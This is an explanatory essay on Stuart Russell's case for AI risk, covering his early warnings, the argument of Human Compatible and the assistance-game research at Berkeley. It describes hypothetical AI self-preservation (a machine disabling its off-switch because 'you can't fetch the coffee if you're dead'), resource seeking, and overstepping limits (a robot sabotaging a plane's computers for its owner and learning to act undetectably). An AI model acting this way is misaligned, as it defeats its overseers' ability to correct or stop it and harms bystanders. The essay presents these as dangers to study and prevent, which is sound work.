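# Stuart Russell's Human Compatible and Reith Lectures: how a leading AI textbook author made the case for AI risk

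## Stuart Russell and his first public warnings, 2014 to 2018

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Since 2014 he has also been one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as humans losing control of machines or going extinct, a possibility known as AI risk. He made this case to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019) and to radio listeners in the 2021 Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual lecture series. Others had made much the same argument for years, but most of them worked outside AI research, and much of the interest in Russell comes from his position inside it.

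Several terms recur in the argument. An *objective* is what designers set a machine to achieve, usually raising or lowering a number such as a game score or the chance that a user clicks on a link. A *utility function* is a more general version of such a number, a rule that assigns a value to every possible outcome. Russell uses *standard model* for the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. A *misspecified* objective leaves out or misstates something people care about. *Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people want. *General-purpose AI*, which others call artificial general intelligence or AGI, could quickly learn the full range of tasks that people can do. *Superintelligence* would far exceed human ability at most of those tasks.

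Russell started in AI as a schoolboy at St Paul's School in London. According to a 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he took a computer science course at a nearby college and wrote a program that taught itself noughts and crosses, then a chess program on Imperial College's mainframe. He studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and became a professor at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. Much of his early research dealt with rational decision-making and why perfect rationality is impossible: an agent would have to weigh the consequences of its actions over the entire future, which no brain or computer can do. He had therefore been studying what machines optimise and how far ahead they can look for decades before he spoke about the dangers of AI.

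When Russell began to warn about AI, he already had the Computers and Thought Award (1995), the leading prize for AI researchers under 35, and fellowships of the main American societies for AI, computing and science. He later gained membership of the US National Academy of Engineering, fellowship of the Royal Society and an OBE, all listed in the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, a University of Cambridge profile. The profile also lists his textbook as used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries.

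AI researchers could dismiss a philosopher or a blogger as someone who did not understand the technology, but it was harder to say this of Russell, whose textbook had taught their own students. In an endorsement of *Human Compatible*, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl called Russell a leading authority, unlike "outside alarmists and futurists". Knowing how present systems work gives a person better grounds for judging arguments about future ones, but nobody has studied a superintelligence, and Russell's standing cannot settle whether or when one will arrive.

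### Warnings before 2014

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised this worry in a 1951 BBC radio lecture, suggesting that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that researchers now find this solution simplistic, because a capable machine with a goal might disable its own switch.

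Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave the argument the form that Russell would adopt. In 1960, after seeing a draughts program learn to play far better than its creator, Wiener warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Five years later I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime colleague of Turing's, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. Russell later put Good's passage on his lecture slides, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, keeps online.

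From the 2000s a more organised group took up the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. The community around him and the forum became known as the rationalists, and they made their case mostly in blog posts and outside universities. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, followed academic conventions more closely. In 2003 he described a superintelligent machine that has the single goal of making paper clips and ends up turning the whole world into a paper clip factory. He developed the argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would share certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources,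 because these help with almost any goal. Writers on AI risk call this claim *instrumental convergence*.

Most AI researchers paid these writers little attention. Russell recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to suspect that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but most of them were outside the field. One plausible reason for the researchers' indifference is that enthusiasm for AI had collapsed in the late 1960s and again after the commercial boom of the 1980s, each time because the machines fell short of the promises. Russell's own Berkeley course had 25 students in 1990, compared with more than 900 when he wrote the book. People who had worked through such a slump had reason to distrust talk of machines that outthink humanity, and perhaps to avoid people who talked that way.

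### Going public

Russell had touched on the question long before. He once read a David Lodge novel in which a young scholar asks a panel of literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them, and it occurred to him that one could ask the leaders of AI what would happen if they succeeded. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, ended with a section on that question but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought it was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

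Russell tried out his ideas in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London, before an audience of mostly retired non-scientists. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives for ever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked superintelligent AI because it would help humanity avoid extinction and, if physics and biology allow, achieve immortality and faster-than-light travel. He also compared it to the arrival of aliens. If they announced that they would land in thirty to fifty years, he said, there would be pandemonium, but the prospect of superintelligence had drawn hardly any response. In a later talk he turned the comparison into a joke in which the aliens email humanity and get an out-of-office reply.

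Russell then reached a much larger audience by writing about a film. In April 2014 National Public Radio asked him to comment on *Transcendence*, and he went to see it in Boston, where he watched activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp. On 19 April the Huffington Post published a short article about the film by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It included his Dulwich line that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history. From then on, Russell writes, he was "publicly committed" to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

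On 1 May, The Independent published a British version by Hawking, Russell and two colleagues (2014), under a headline that began with Hawking's name and omitted Russell's. They described recent advances such as self-driving cars and a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as mere symptoms of an arms race in computing. The nearer dangers they mentioned were autonomous weapons and economic upheaval. For the longer term, they argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and they cited Good's intelligence explosion. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers and develop weapons that people cannot understand. They wrote that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can. They complained that little serious research on these issues took place outside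 a handful of non-profit institutes, and named four, including Yudkowsky's MIRI.

The article explained why a superintelligence would be powerful but not why it would do harm, and it relied mostly on the reputations of its four signatories. The signatories also had ties to the institutes they recommended. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of another of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, as the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) mentioned when it publicised the article.

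In 2014 Russell also arrived at what he came to regard as the remedy. He was on sabbatical in Paris, where he sang tenor in a choir and learned his parts on the Metro on the way to rehearsals. One winter evening, while he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his headphones, it struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". He told Quanta Magazine that he saw how a machine could learn what that was a few months later, when he talked with Bostrom at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry. They discussed inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had introduced in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse technique starts from a person's behaviour and works out what reward they are pursuing. In his 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell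 gave the example of a household robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up some brown things in a noisy machine and then look happy. The robot should learn from this that people value coffee in the morning. A machine that is unsure what people want could use the same method to find out.

Russell told this story years after the event, and his accounts differ slightly. *AI and Uncertainty*, which draws on a 2022 interview, places the insight that the machine must be uncertain during the Metro ride, while the earlier version links it to Bostrom. Either way, the ride gave Russell something to propose. He was already a critic of his field, having given the Dulwich talk earlier.

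### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

The explanation missing from the Hawking article came in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate one another. Warnings about AI from Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had been making headlines, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier was tired of them. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, called the techniques of AI useful but attacked the mythology around them, which he compared to a religion that awaits an all-powerful being. He blamed this mythology for the cycle of overpromising and collapse. He argued that it also hides human labour, because translation software depends on examples from millions of translators, who receive nothing for them. As for the danger itself, he argued that if somebody invented cheap, printable drones that kill people, it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm directed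 them. He concluded that society should control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm.

Edge asked for replies of up to 500 words, and Russell fitted much of the argument of his later book into "Of Myths and Moonshine". He began with Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had spoken of centuries in the Edge debate, and Russell answered that a breakthrough can come within hours of an expert's denial.

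The analogy has limits. Physicists already knew that the nucleus held immense energy and lacked a way to release it. Szilard was right, but many other confident forecasts came to nothing, including those that AI's founders made for their 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. But Russell used the analogy to support only a modest claim. He wrote that nobody needs a proof that AI will end the world, only a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal.

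He then rejected the arguments he thought were bad, including crude extrapolation from Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and the idea that a machine might spontaneously develop consciousness and evil intent. He complained that many of the Edge contributors were answering these arguments and ignoring Omohundro and Bostrom.

The remaining worry was about competence. Machines are becoming better at making high-quality decisions, where quality means the expected utility of an action. This is the value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, according to a utility function that a human designer supplies. Quality in this sense does not depend on awareness, malice or whether the utility function is a good one. This last point matters because human values are very hard to pin down, so the function may not match them. Any sufficiently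 capable system will also act to preserve itself and acquire resources, because a machine without power or means cannot complete its task.

Russell added a mathematical reason why a small omission can do great damage. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, the solution will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. One of these may be something people care about. A few months later, he gave Quanta Magazine the example of a household robot that has to feed hungry children when the fridge is empty. Its objective covers dinner but leaves out the family's feelings about the cat, so it puts the cat in the oven. The cat's welfare falls to zero because lowering it helps the robot provide dinner. Russell said "often" because a system has no reason to change a variable that has no bearing on its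 goal. The danger arises when changing a neglected variable helps the system meet its objective, and a more capable system can find more ways to do this.

Russell warned that a decision-maker of this kind could have an irreversible effect on humanity if it were connected to the internet, and through it to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. This was the closest he came to answering Lanier. Lanier's remedy works if governments can restrict the dangerous devices as a class, but the system Russell described would act through equipment people already depend on, and the harmful plan would come from the algorithm itself. Russell did not address Lanier's economic complaint.

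In Russell's account, the risk came from the mainstream aim of AI research, not from an evil genius. That aim had always been to make better decisions for any goal, and it had billions of dollars a year behind it. Russell asked the field to change the aim and build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion, which physicists treat as part of their work. He thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected, though in 2023 he signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful systems.

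Russell admitted to Quanta Magazine in 2015 that he used the word "provably" to provoke. He said human values might always remain somewhat mysterious, but he hoped to prove the weaker claim that a machine that has the basics right cannot do very much harm. Even this is limited by Turing's discovery that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. If an AI system could rewrite itself into any program, no proof would cover all of its successors. Russell replied that real systems rewrite themselves based only on their existing code and experience, but he conceded that researchers knew little about how much this narrows the possibilities.

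### Davos and the Terminator

Most people learned of Russell's views through journalists, and he recounts one such episode in his book. At the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, someone asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. He guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime. He added that this was "strictly off the record" and reminded the room that the meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may attribute a remark to its speaker. By Russell's account, quoted by Dihal (2020) in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, the Daily Telegraph published an article online less than two hours later that cited him and carried pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. The meeting was most likely that of January 2015, when he helped to lead an untelevised session whose topics included "the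 realities of artificial superintelligence", according to Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015).

Other coverage was similar. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* reduced the 2014 article to Hawking and Siri. When Russell compared AI to nuclear fission in an interview with the journal *Science*, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Researcher* began with the new Terminator film and robot overlords. Some reporters avoided such imagery. On 22 January 2015 Russell spoke on the record in Davos, on a televised panel that the World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015) advertised as a discussion of how AI would change people's lives. Carter (2015), in *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite*, opened with a robot that does the laundry and added that the rosy picture came with a warning.

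Images of the Terminator did particular damage to Russell's case. A reader who saw a hostile, human-shaped robot beside his name would think he was warning that machines would turn against people out of malice, a theory he had rejected on Edge. His actual concern, a misspecified objective, is much harder to illustrate. Russell was partly responsible, because he and his co-authors had used a Hollywood film as the occasion for their 2014 article, and its sentence about the last event in human history made an easy headline.

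### The open letter and the Berkeley centre

Russell took a quieter line with other researchers. In January 2015 he drafted and was the first to sign an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more powerful. Thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of the money that Musk, the letter's 37th signatory, had given for such work, according to Quanta Magazine. The mild wording probably helped, since a scientist could sign without believing that superintelligence was near or even especially dangerous.

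In August 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with colleagues there and at Cornell and the University of Michigan. The foundation Good Ventures gave it about $5.6 million over five years on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy also backed Yudkowsky's MIRI, so some of the center's funding came from donors who already took the rationalists seriously. But the academic setting was new, and doctoral students in a leading computer science department could now work on AI risk under well-known professors and publish at the field's main conferences.

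The group soon expressed the idea from the Metro mathematically. In 2016 its members modelled a person and a robot working towards the same goal, which only the person knows, and in 2017 they worked out when such a robot would let the person switch it off. Meanwhile, Russell kept arguing in public, exchanging articles with Oren Etzioni, a sceptical AI researcher, in 2016. The next year he worked with the Future of Life Institute on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of assassin drones, which he presented at a United Nations meeting on weapons.

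## The book Human Compatible (2019) and how it makes its case

Viking published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in the United States in October 2019, and Allen Lane published a British edition the same year. Russell wrote it for general readers, though he says in the preface that he also hopes to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. The first three of the book's ten chapters cover intelligence and the future of AI, the next three cover misuse and loss of control, and the last four cover a different way of building machines.

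Russell argues that AI researchers build machines that pursue fixed objectives, and that these objectives will be wrong because people cannot write down everything they care about. When a weak machine has a wrong objective, its owners can switch it off and try again, but a machine more capable than its makers will achieve the objective and resist correction. He concludes that researchers should instead build machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. Russell spends much of the book making these steps feel ordinary, starting with something most of his readers use every day.

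### The news feed

Social media companies use algorithms to choose what each user sees. Designers typically set them to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. Russell argues that changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict is a more effective way to do this than showing them what they already like. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable than moderates, so an algorithm that learns by trial and error will push people towards the extremes. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He then invites the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

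Russell's example of algorithms that maximize clicks is a clever place to start, because readers who would dismiss a story about superintelligence may already distrust their phones. The example also has most of the elements of his later argument, since a machine with a fixed objective and no malice causes a vast side effect that nobody intended. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Russell for its podcast, retold it with viewing time in place of clicks and compared the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat.

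The comparison with Midas holds only in part. Clicks are a poor measure of what users value, so the objective did leave out something people care about. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured emotional posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. But Midas starved because of his own wish, whereas the companies made a great deal of money from theirs. Economists would call the harm an externality because it falls on people outside the bargain. An algorithm that understood its owner's wishes perfectly might still have maximized clicks. Russell anticipates some of this in chapter 5, where he tells readers who find advertising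 revenue an ignoble goal to imagine a machine that has to cure cancer. That is a cleaner case of a misspecified objective, but it is hypothetical, so it lacks the persuasive force of a real example like the news feed.

The claim that algorithms reshape their users also depends on designers training the system to maximise engagement over a long period, a condition Russell does not spell out in the chapter. A system that only predicts the next click has no incentive to change what the user will want next month. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues, makes this point and tests ways of predicting such shifts on simulated users. The paper shows that the mechanism is plausible, but it does not establish that Facebook or YouTube radicalised anyone in this way.

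Field experiments have since found much smaller effects than Russell described. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people. Over ten days, feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment could detect effects that build up over many years, or that work through politicians and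 journalists who adapt to whatever spreads. Still, Russell stated a conjecture about the political consequences as fact. His weaker claim, that a system optimised for clicks will serve people things they would not choose on reflection, has held up better.

### Intelligence as getting what you want

Chapter 2 begins its account of intelligence with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which swims for longer when it senses that glucose is increasing and tumbles more when glucose is decreasing. It has no brain and cannot learn, so it would keep following trails of glucose even if every one led to poison. Yet its behaviour depends on what it senses and tends to get it more glucose, and Russell counts that as a small amount of intelligence. He defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived.

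Russell leaves consciousness out of the definition on purpose. He asks the reader to imagine inspecting a program and finding that it will carry out a plan to destroy humanity when it runs. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change that prediction.

Russell uses utility theory to define precisely what it means to want something. In the eighteenth century the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli noticed that people do not judge bets by their average payout. Russell illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10 million and a 1 per cent chance of slightly more than $1 billion. The gamble is worth a dollar more on average, but he expects most readers to take the certain money, and his graduate students wanted roughly even odds of winning the billion before they would gamble. Bernoulli proposed that people care about utility, which rises more slowly than money. In the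 twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few simple rules acts as though maximising expected utility. One rule, transitivity, requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. AI researchers adopted this idea of rationality and built machines to fit it.

In what Russell calls the standard model, AI systems are built to optimise a fixed objective. He finds the same habit in the control systems of jumbo jets and insulin pumps, in economics and in statistics. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor doubted in January 2020 that experts promote the standard model as the main way to think about AI. The reviewer thought that people mostly use it as a simple way to talk about goals in the abstract, and that few of them defend it against Russell. That is a fair point about theory, but it matters less in practice, because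 an engineer who picks a number and trains a system to raise it runs the risk Russell describes whether or not the engineer would defend the approach.

### Harms that readers already know

Chapter 4 covers the misuse of AI. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept an estimated twenty billion pages of files and needed a huge network of informants, and Russell points out that software can now do such work cheaply. He also describes blackmail programs that find evidence of misbehaviour and demand money, with the payments giving them a perfect signal to learn from. When he suggested to a computer security expert in 2015 that this might soon be feasible, the expert laughed and said it was already happening.

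Russell argues that autonomous weapons make it easier to scale up attacks. Each additional piloted drone requires another person, but an additional autonomous weapon does not, so an attacker who buys a million times more of them can do a million times more killing. Attacks could also grow gradually from a hundred deaths to a hundred thousand, without a step as stark as the first use of a nuclear bomb.

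Russell uses a thought experiment about house painting to explain how technology affects employment. If paintbrushes were one hair wide, painting a house would take thousands of years of labour and nobody would employ a painter. Wider brushes make painting affordable and create jobs, but rollers, spray guns and teams of robots then eliminate them. Technology can therefore raise employment in a trade up to a peak and then destroy it. On algorithmic bias, he cites a 2015 report in *Glamour* that the first woman in Google's image results for "CEO" was Barbie, twelve rows down. He blames this more on the culture that produced the data than on any intention at Google.

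Few of these harms come from a misspecified objective. A weapon that kills the people its owner selected has worked as intended, and so has a blackmail program. Russell separates the two problems when he writes that simple-minded killer robots are not the main source of existential risk. The chapter's closest example of a misspecified objective is a government that scores its citizens' behaviour. People learn to raise their scores, as universities have learned to rise in rankings without improving their teaching, and an act of kindness becomes a way to earn points. The chapter therefore adds little to the central argument, but it shows readers who worry about present harms that Russell worries about them too.

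### Gorillas, Midas and coffee

Chapter 5 argues that humans could lose control of AI, and opens with an uneasy comparison to gorillas. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and the gorillas' future now depends on what people allow them. Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy among more intelligent machines. He does not rest his case on this problem. If unease were all anyone had, he writes, the only sensible response would be to ban work on general-purpose AI.

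Russell thinks a ban on AI research would fail. Much of the progress happens on whiteboards, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. The incentives to continue are also enormous. Giving everyone on Earth a respectable living standard by rich-country norms would raise world output from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra income is worth roughly $13,500 trillion today. He admits such figures are crude, but they explain why he looks for a better design instead of trying to stop the research.

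Russell uses the story of King Midas to explain exactly what would go wrong. Suppose people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the medical literature within hours, proposes millions of compounds and then gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. If they ask it to reverse the acidification of the oceans, it invents a catalyst for a rapid reaction between sea and air. This restores the oceans but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. Both goals are admirable, so greed cannot be blamed for either disaster.

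In a more modest example, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 180 miles per hour. If its owner adds that it must obey the speed limit, it swerves through traffic to stay at the limit, and if the owner forbids that, it finds another workaround. Engineers can eventually fix these problems in a car because they can test it for millions of miles with a human ready to take over, but they can't test a system that acts on the whole world this way.

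Midas problems would be tolerable if people could always turn the machine off, as Turing suggested. Russell answers with what is probably the book's best-known line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently intelligent machine told to fetch coffee will work out that it can't do so if someone switches it off first, so disabling the switch becomes part of the task, even if nobody has given the machine a survival instinct. By the same reasoning, it would seek money and computing power because they help it reach its goal. This is Omohundro's instrumental convergence, which Russell illustrates with an everyday task.

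All of this assumes a machine that can foresee and prevent interference, and that follows its objective literally. Several scientists rejected the second assumption in particular. Russell replied to such objections in chapter 6, which he adapted for the magazine IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In the article, he again blamed the fixed objective.

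### The three principles

Russell's alternative takes the form of three principles. He offers them as guidance for researchers, not as laws to program into a machine:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell defines preferences very broadly. They cover everything, from pizza toppings to the fate of distant descendants, that could affect a person's choice between two lives they might lead, if they could watch a fully detailed film of each. A machine that serves only these preferences attaches no value to its own existence and would protect itself only when that helped someone.

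Uncertainty about what people want keeps such a machine under control. A machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to stop, even if people scream at it to. If it is unsure what they want, their attempt to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something wrong, which gives it a reason to let them. Russell sets out the mathematics in chapter 8, using the example of a woman called Harriet and her robot, Robbie. When Harriet accepts a window seat on a plane without checking whether an aisle seat is free, Robbie infers that she probably does not care much for aisle seats.

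Critics had asked whose values Russell planned to install in machines, and he answers that he would install nobody's. The machine would instead predict what each person wants. A domestic robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat there, but it would not become vegetarian itself and could still grill steaks for the neighbours. A machine that watched a corrupt official take bribes would learn that he badly wants to send his children to university, but it would not learn to take bribes. Russell's later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes the point more generally, arguing that people cannot always put their values into words and so need technology that responds to those values, whatever they are.

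Russell gives reasons to think the industry might adopt the idea. Cautious robots would sell better, and one company's careless robot, like the household robot that cooks the cat in his earlier example, could ruin the whole industry. Evidence about human preferences is also plentiful. Even an alien who visited while everyone was on holiday could learn from carpets that people like soft floors, and from vases in the middle of tables that people don't want vases broken. But Russell also notes that companies racing to build self-driving cars had put speed ahead of careful engineering.

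### Whose preferences count

The scheme works most neatly with one human and one robot, and chapter 9 begins to show the problems with that picture. In one example, the robot Robbie serves only Harriet, who has forgotten her wedding anniversary and arranged to meet the UN secretary-general that evening. Robbie causes a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell does not think legal liability would solve this, because it would teach Robbie to act undetectably. If Harriet enjoyed other people's suffering, a loyal Robbie would look for ways to make them suffer.

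Robbie therefore has to consider everyone, and Russell favours weighting each person's preferences equally. He takes this from utilitarianism, especially from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people's own wants should decide what is good for them. Harsanyi also gave a kind of proof. Suppose that each individual is rational, that the decision-maker acting on their behalf is rational too, and that the decision-maker is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every individual is. Then the decision-maker must be maximising a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, where each *U* is one person's utility and each *w* is that person's weight.

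Choosing the weights is the hard part. A person's choices are evidence of the order and relative strength of their preferences, but not of how to scale those preferences against other people's. If a machine scores Harriet's preferences from 0 to 10 and her neighbour's from 0 to 1,000, adding the scores makes the neighbour count far more. Multiplying all of Harriet's scores by a hundred would change none of her choices, so watching her cannot settle which scale is fair. Treating people equally therefore requires a moral decision about how to compare them. Harsanyi made another moral decision when he proposed ignoring any wish to make others worse off, in order to exclude sadists.

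Another difficulty is that people's preferences can be inconsistent. A person who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain and pineapple to sausage will always want a different pizza from the one they have. Russell replies that a robot can satisfy only the consistent part of what someone wants, which here means serving any pizza at all.

Preferences also change over time, which Russell concedes is a serious philosophical challenge to the idea of provably beneficial AI. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences could change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as he accuses the news feed of doing. His proposal therefore needs a rule about which influences on people's preferences are acceptable, and his three principles do not supply one.

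### Timing, probability and gaps

Russell usually refuses to say when superintelligent AI will arrive, pointing to the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He also expects machines to overtake people in one area after another, with no clear threshold. When pressed, he suggests about eighty years. He calls this considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's forecast, which puts human-level AI around mid-century. He thought success in the next few years quite unlikely because several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, but he warned that breakthroughs can come suddenly. He compared researchers who deny that their field will succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises to run out of petrol first.

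Russell argues that if people build machines more capable than themselves on the standard model, they should expect to lose control. He does not estimate the probability of catastrophe. Readers can accept his conditional claim without accepting any forecast, which makes it hard to refute. But it also gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on this danger compared with others.

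Russell does not describe in any detail how a machine would take power, and instead refers readers to the opening story of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. For most of the book he writes as if a machine's objective were simply the one people gave it, but at the end of chapter 8 he admits that this is too simple. He says it is unclear in what sense even AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has the purpose of winning, and that talk of a robot with a given purpose cannot support theorems about real machines.

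Human Compatible also contains little about law. Russell argued that general regulation would make sense only once researchers knew how to design safe systems. At a 2018 workshop at his Berkeley centre, participants considered what to do if superintelligence were certain to arrive within a decade. His answer was to persuade developers to build a system that only answers questions, and to use the time to make it safe.

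### Reviews and the 2023 edition

The general press liked the book. Ian Sample of the Guardian called it the most important book on AI that year, and the Financial Times praised its "bracing intellectual rigour" and dry humour. In Times Higher Education, John Gilbey was impressed by its bold attempt to judge where AI was heading. James McConnachie of the Sunday Times found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy, but still called the book "fascinating and significant", the only words from his review that the publisher printed.

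Russell expects that once machines do most routine work, people will earn their living by helping one another live well, and will have to "become good at being human". In the Church Times, the psychotherapist Mark Vernon complained that the book gives little sense of what that would involve. Russell would partly agree, since he calls the scientific understanding of happiness and fulfilment very weak and wants decades of research on it.

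The book was longlisted for the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year award in 2019. By March 2026, 22,807 Goodreads users had marked it as a book they wanted to read. Penguin reissued it in Britain on 28 September 2023, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023). The new edition adds an afterword of about 25 pages on events since 2019, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The original ten chapters keep their page numbers, so Russell seems to have left his argument unchanged.

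## Machines that are unsure what people want: the proposal and its critics

Russell's three principles call for a machine that serves human preferences but starts out unsure what they are. Engineers had a good reason for leaving out this *objective uncertainty*. In the usual mathematical model of a machine that acts step by step, uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to how the machine should behave if it can never learn more. For example, a robot that thinks a task is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20 to its owner should act exactly as if the task were worth 10. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley saw that a machine can learn more when a person is present, because the person's actions are evidence about the reward.

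### Two players, one payoff

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the idea as a game between a human and a robot. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Russell was a co-author. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

- the possible states of the world, and the actions open to each player
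- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- a parameter, θ (theta), that stands for what the human wants
- a reward function, which turns any combination of state, actions and θ into a number
- a *prior*, meaning the probabilities that both players attach to each possible θ and starting state before play begins
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

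At the start, only Harriet learns θ. At each step she and Robbie both see the state of the world, act, see what the other did and collect the same reward, which depends on θ. Robbie therefore has a fixed goal, to raise Harriet's reward, but has to find out what that involves.

Unlike the older inverse technique, the game does not require Harriet to behave as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee quickly and silently teaches it poorly. Because the payoff is shared, Harriet gains by explaining and Robbie gains by asking, without anyone programming these behaviors.

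In a small example from the paper, Harriet and Robbie make office supplies. Harriet goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, Harriet very slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and Robbie would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, Robbie infers that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses 0.02 on her turn but gains 4.1 on Robbie's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

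The researchers found the same effect in simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid. A simulated person who toured all the rewarding areas taught the robot more than one who went straight to the best area and stayed there. The researchers concluded that designers should expect people who know a robot is learning from them to adjust their behaviour. A robot that doesn't account for this adjustment will misinterpret what they do.

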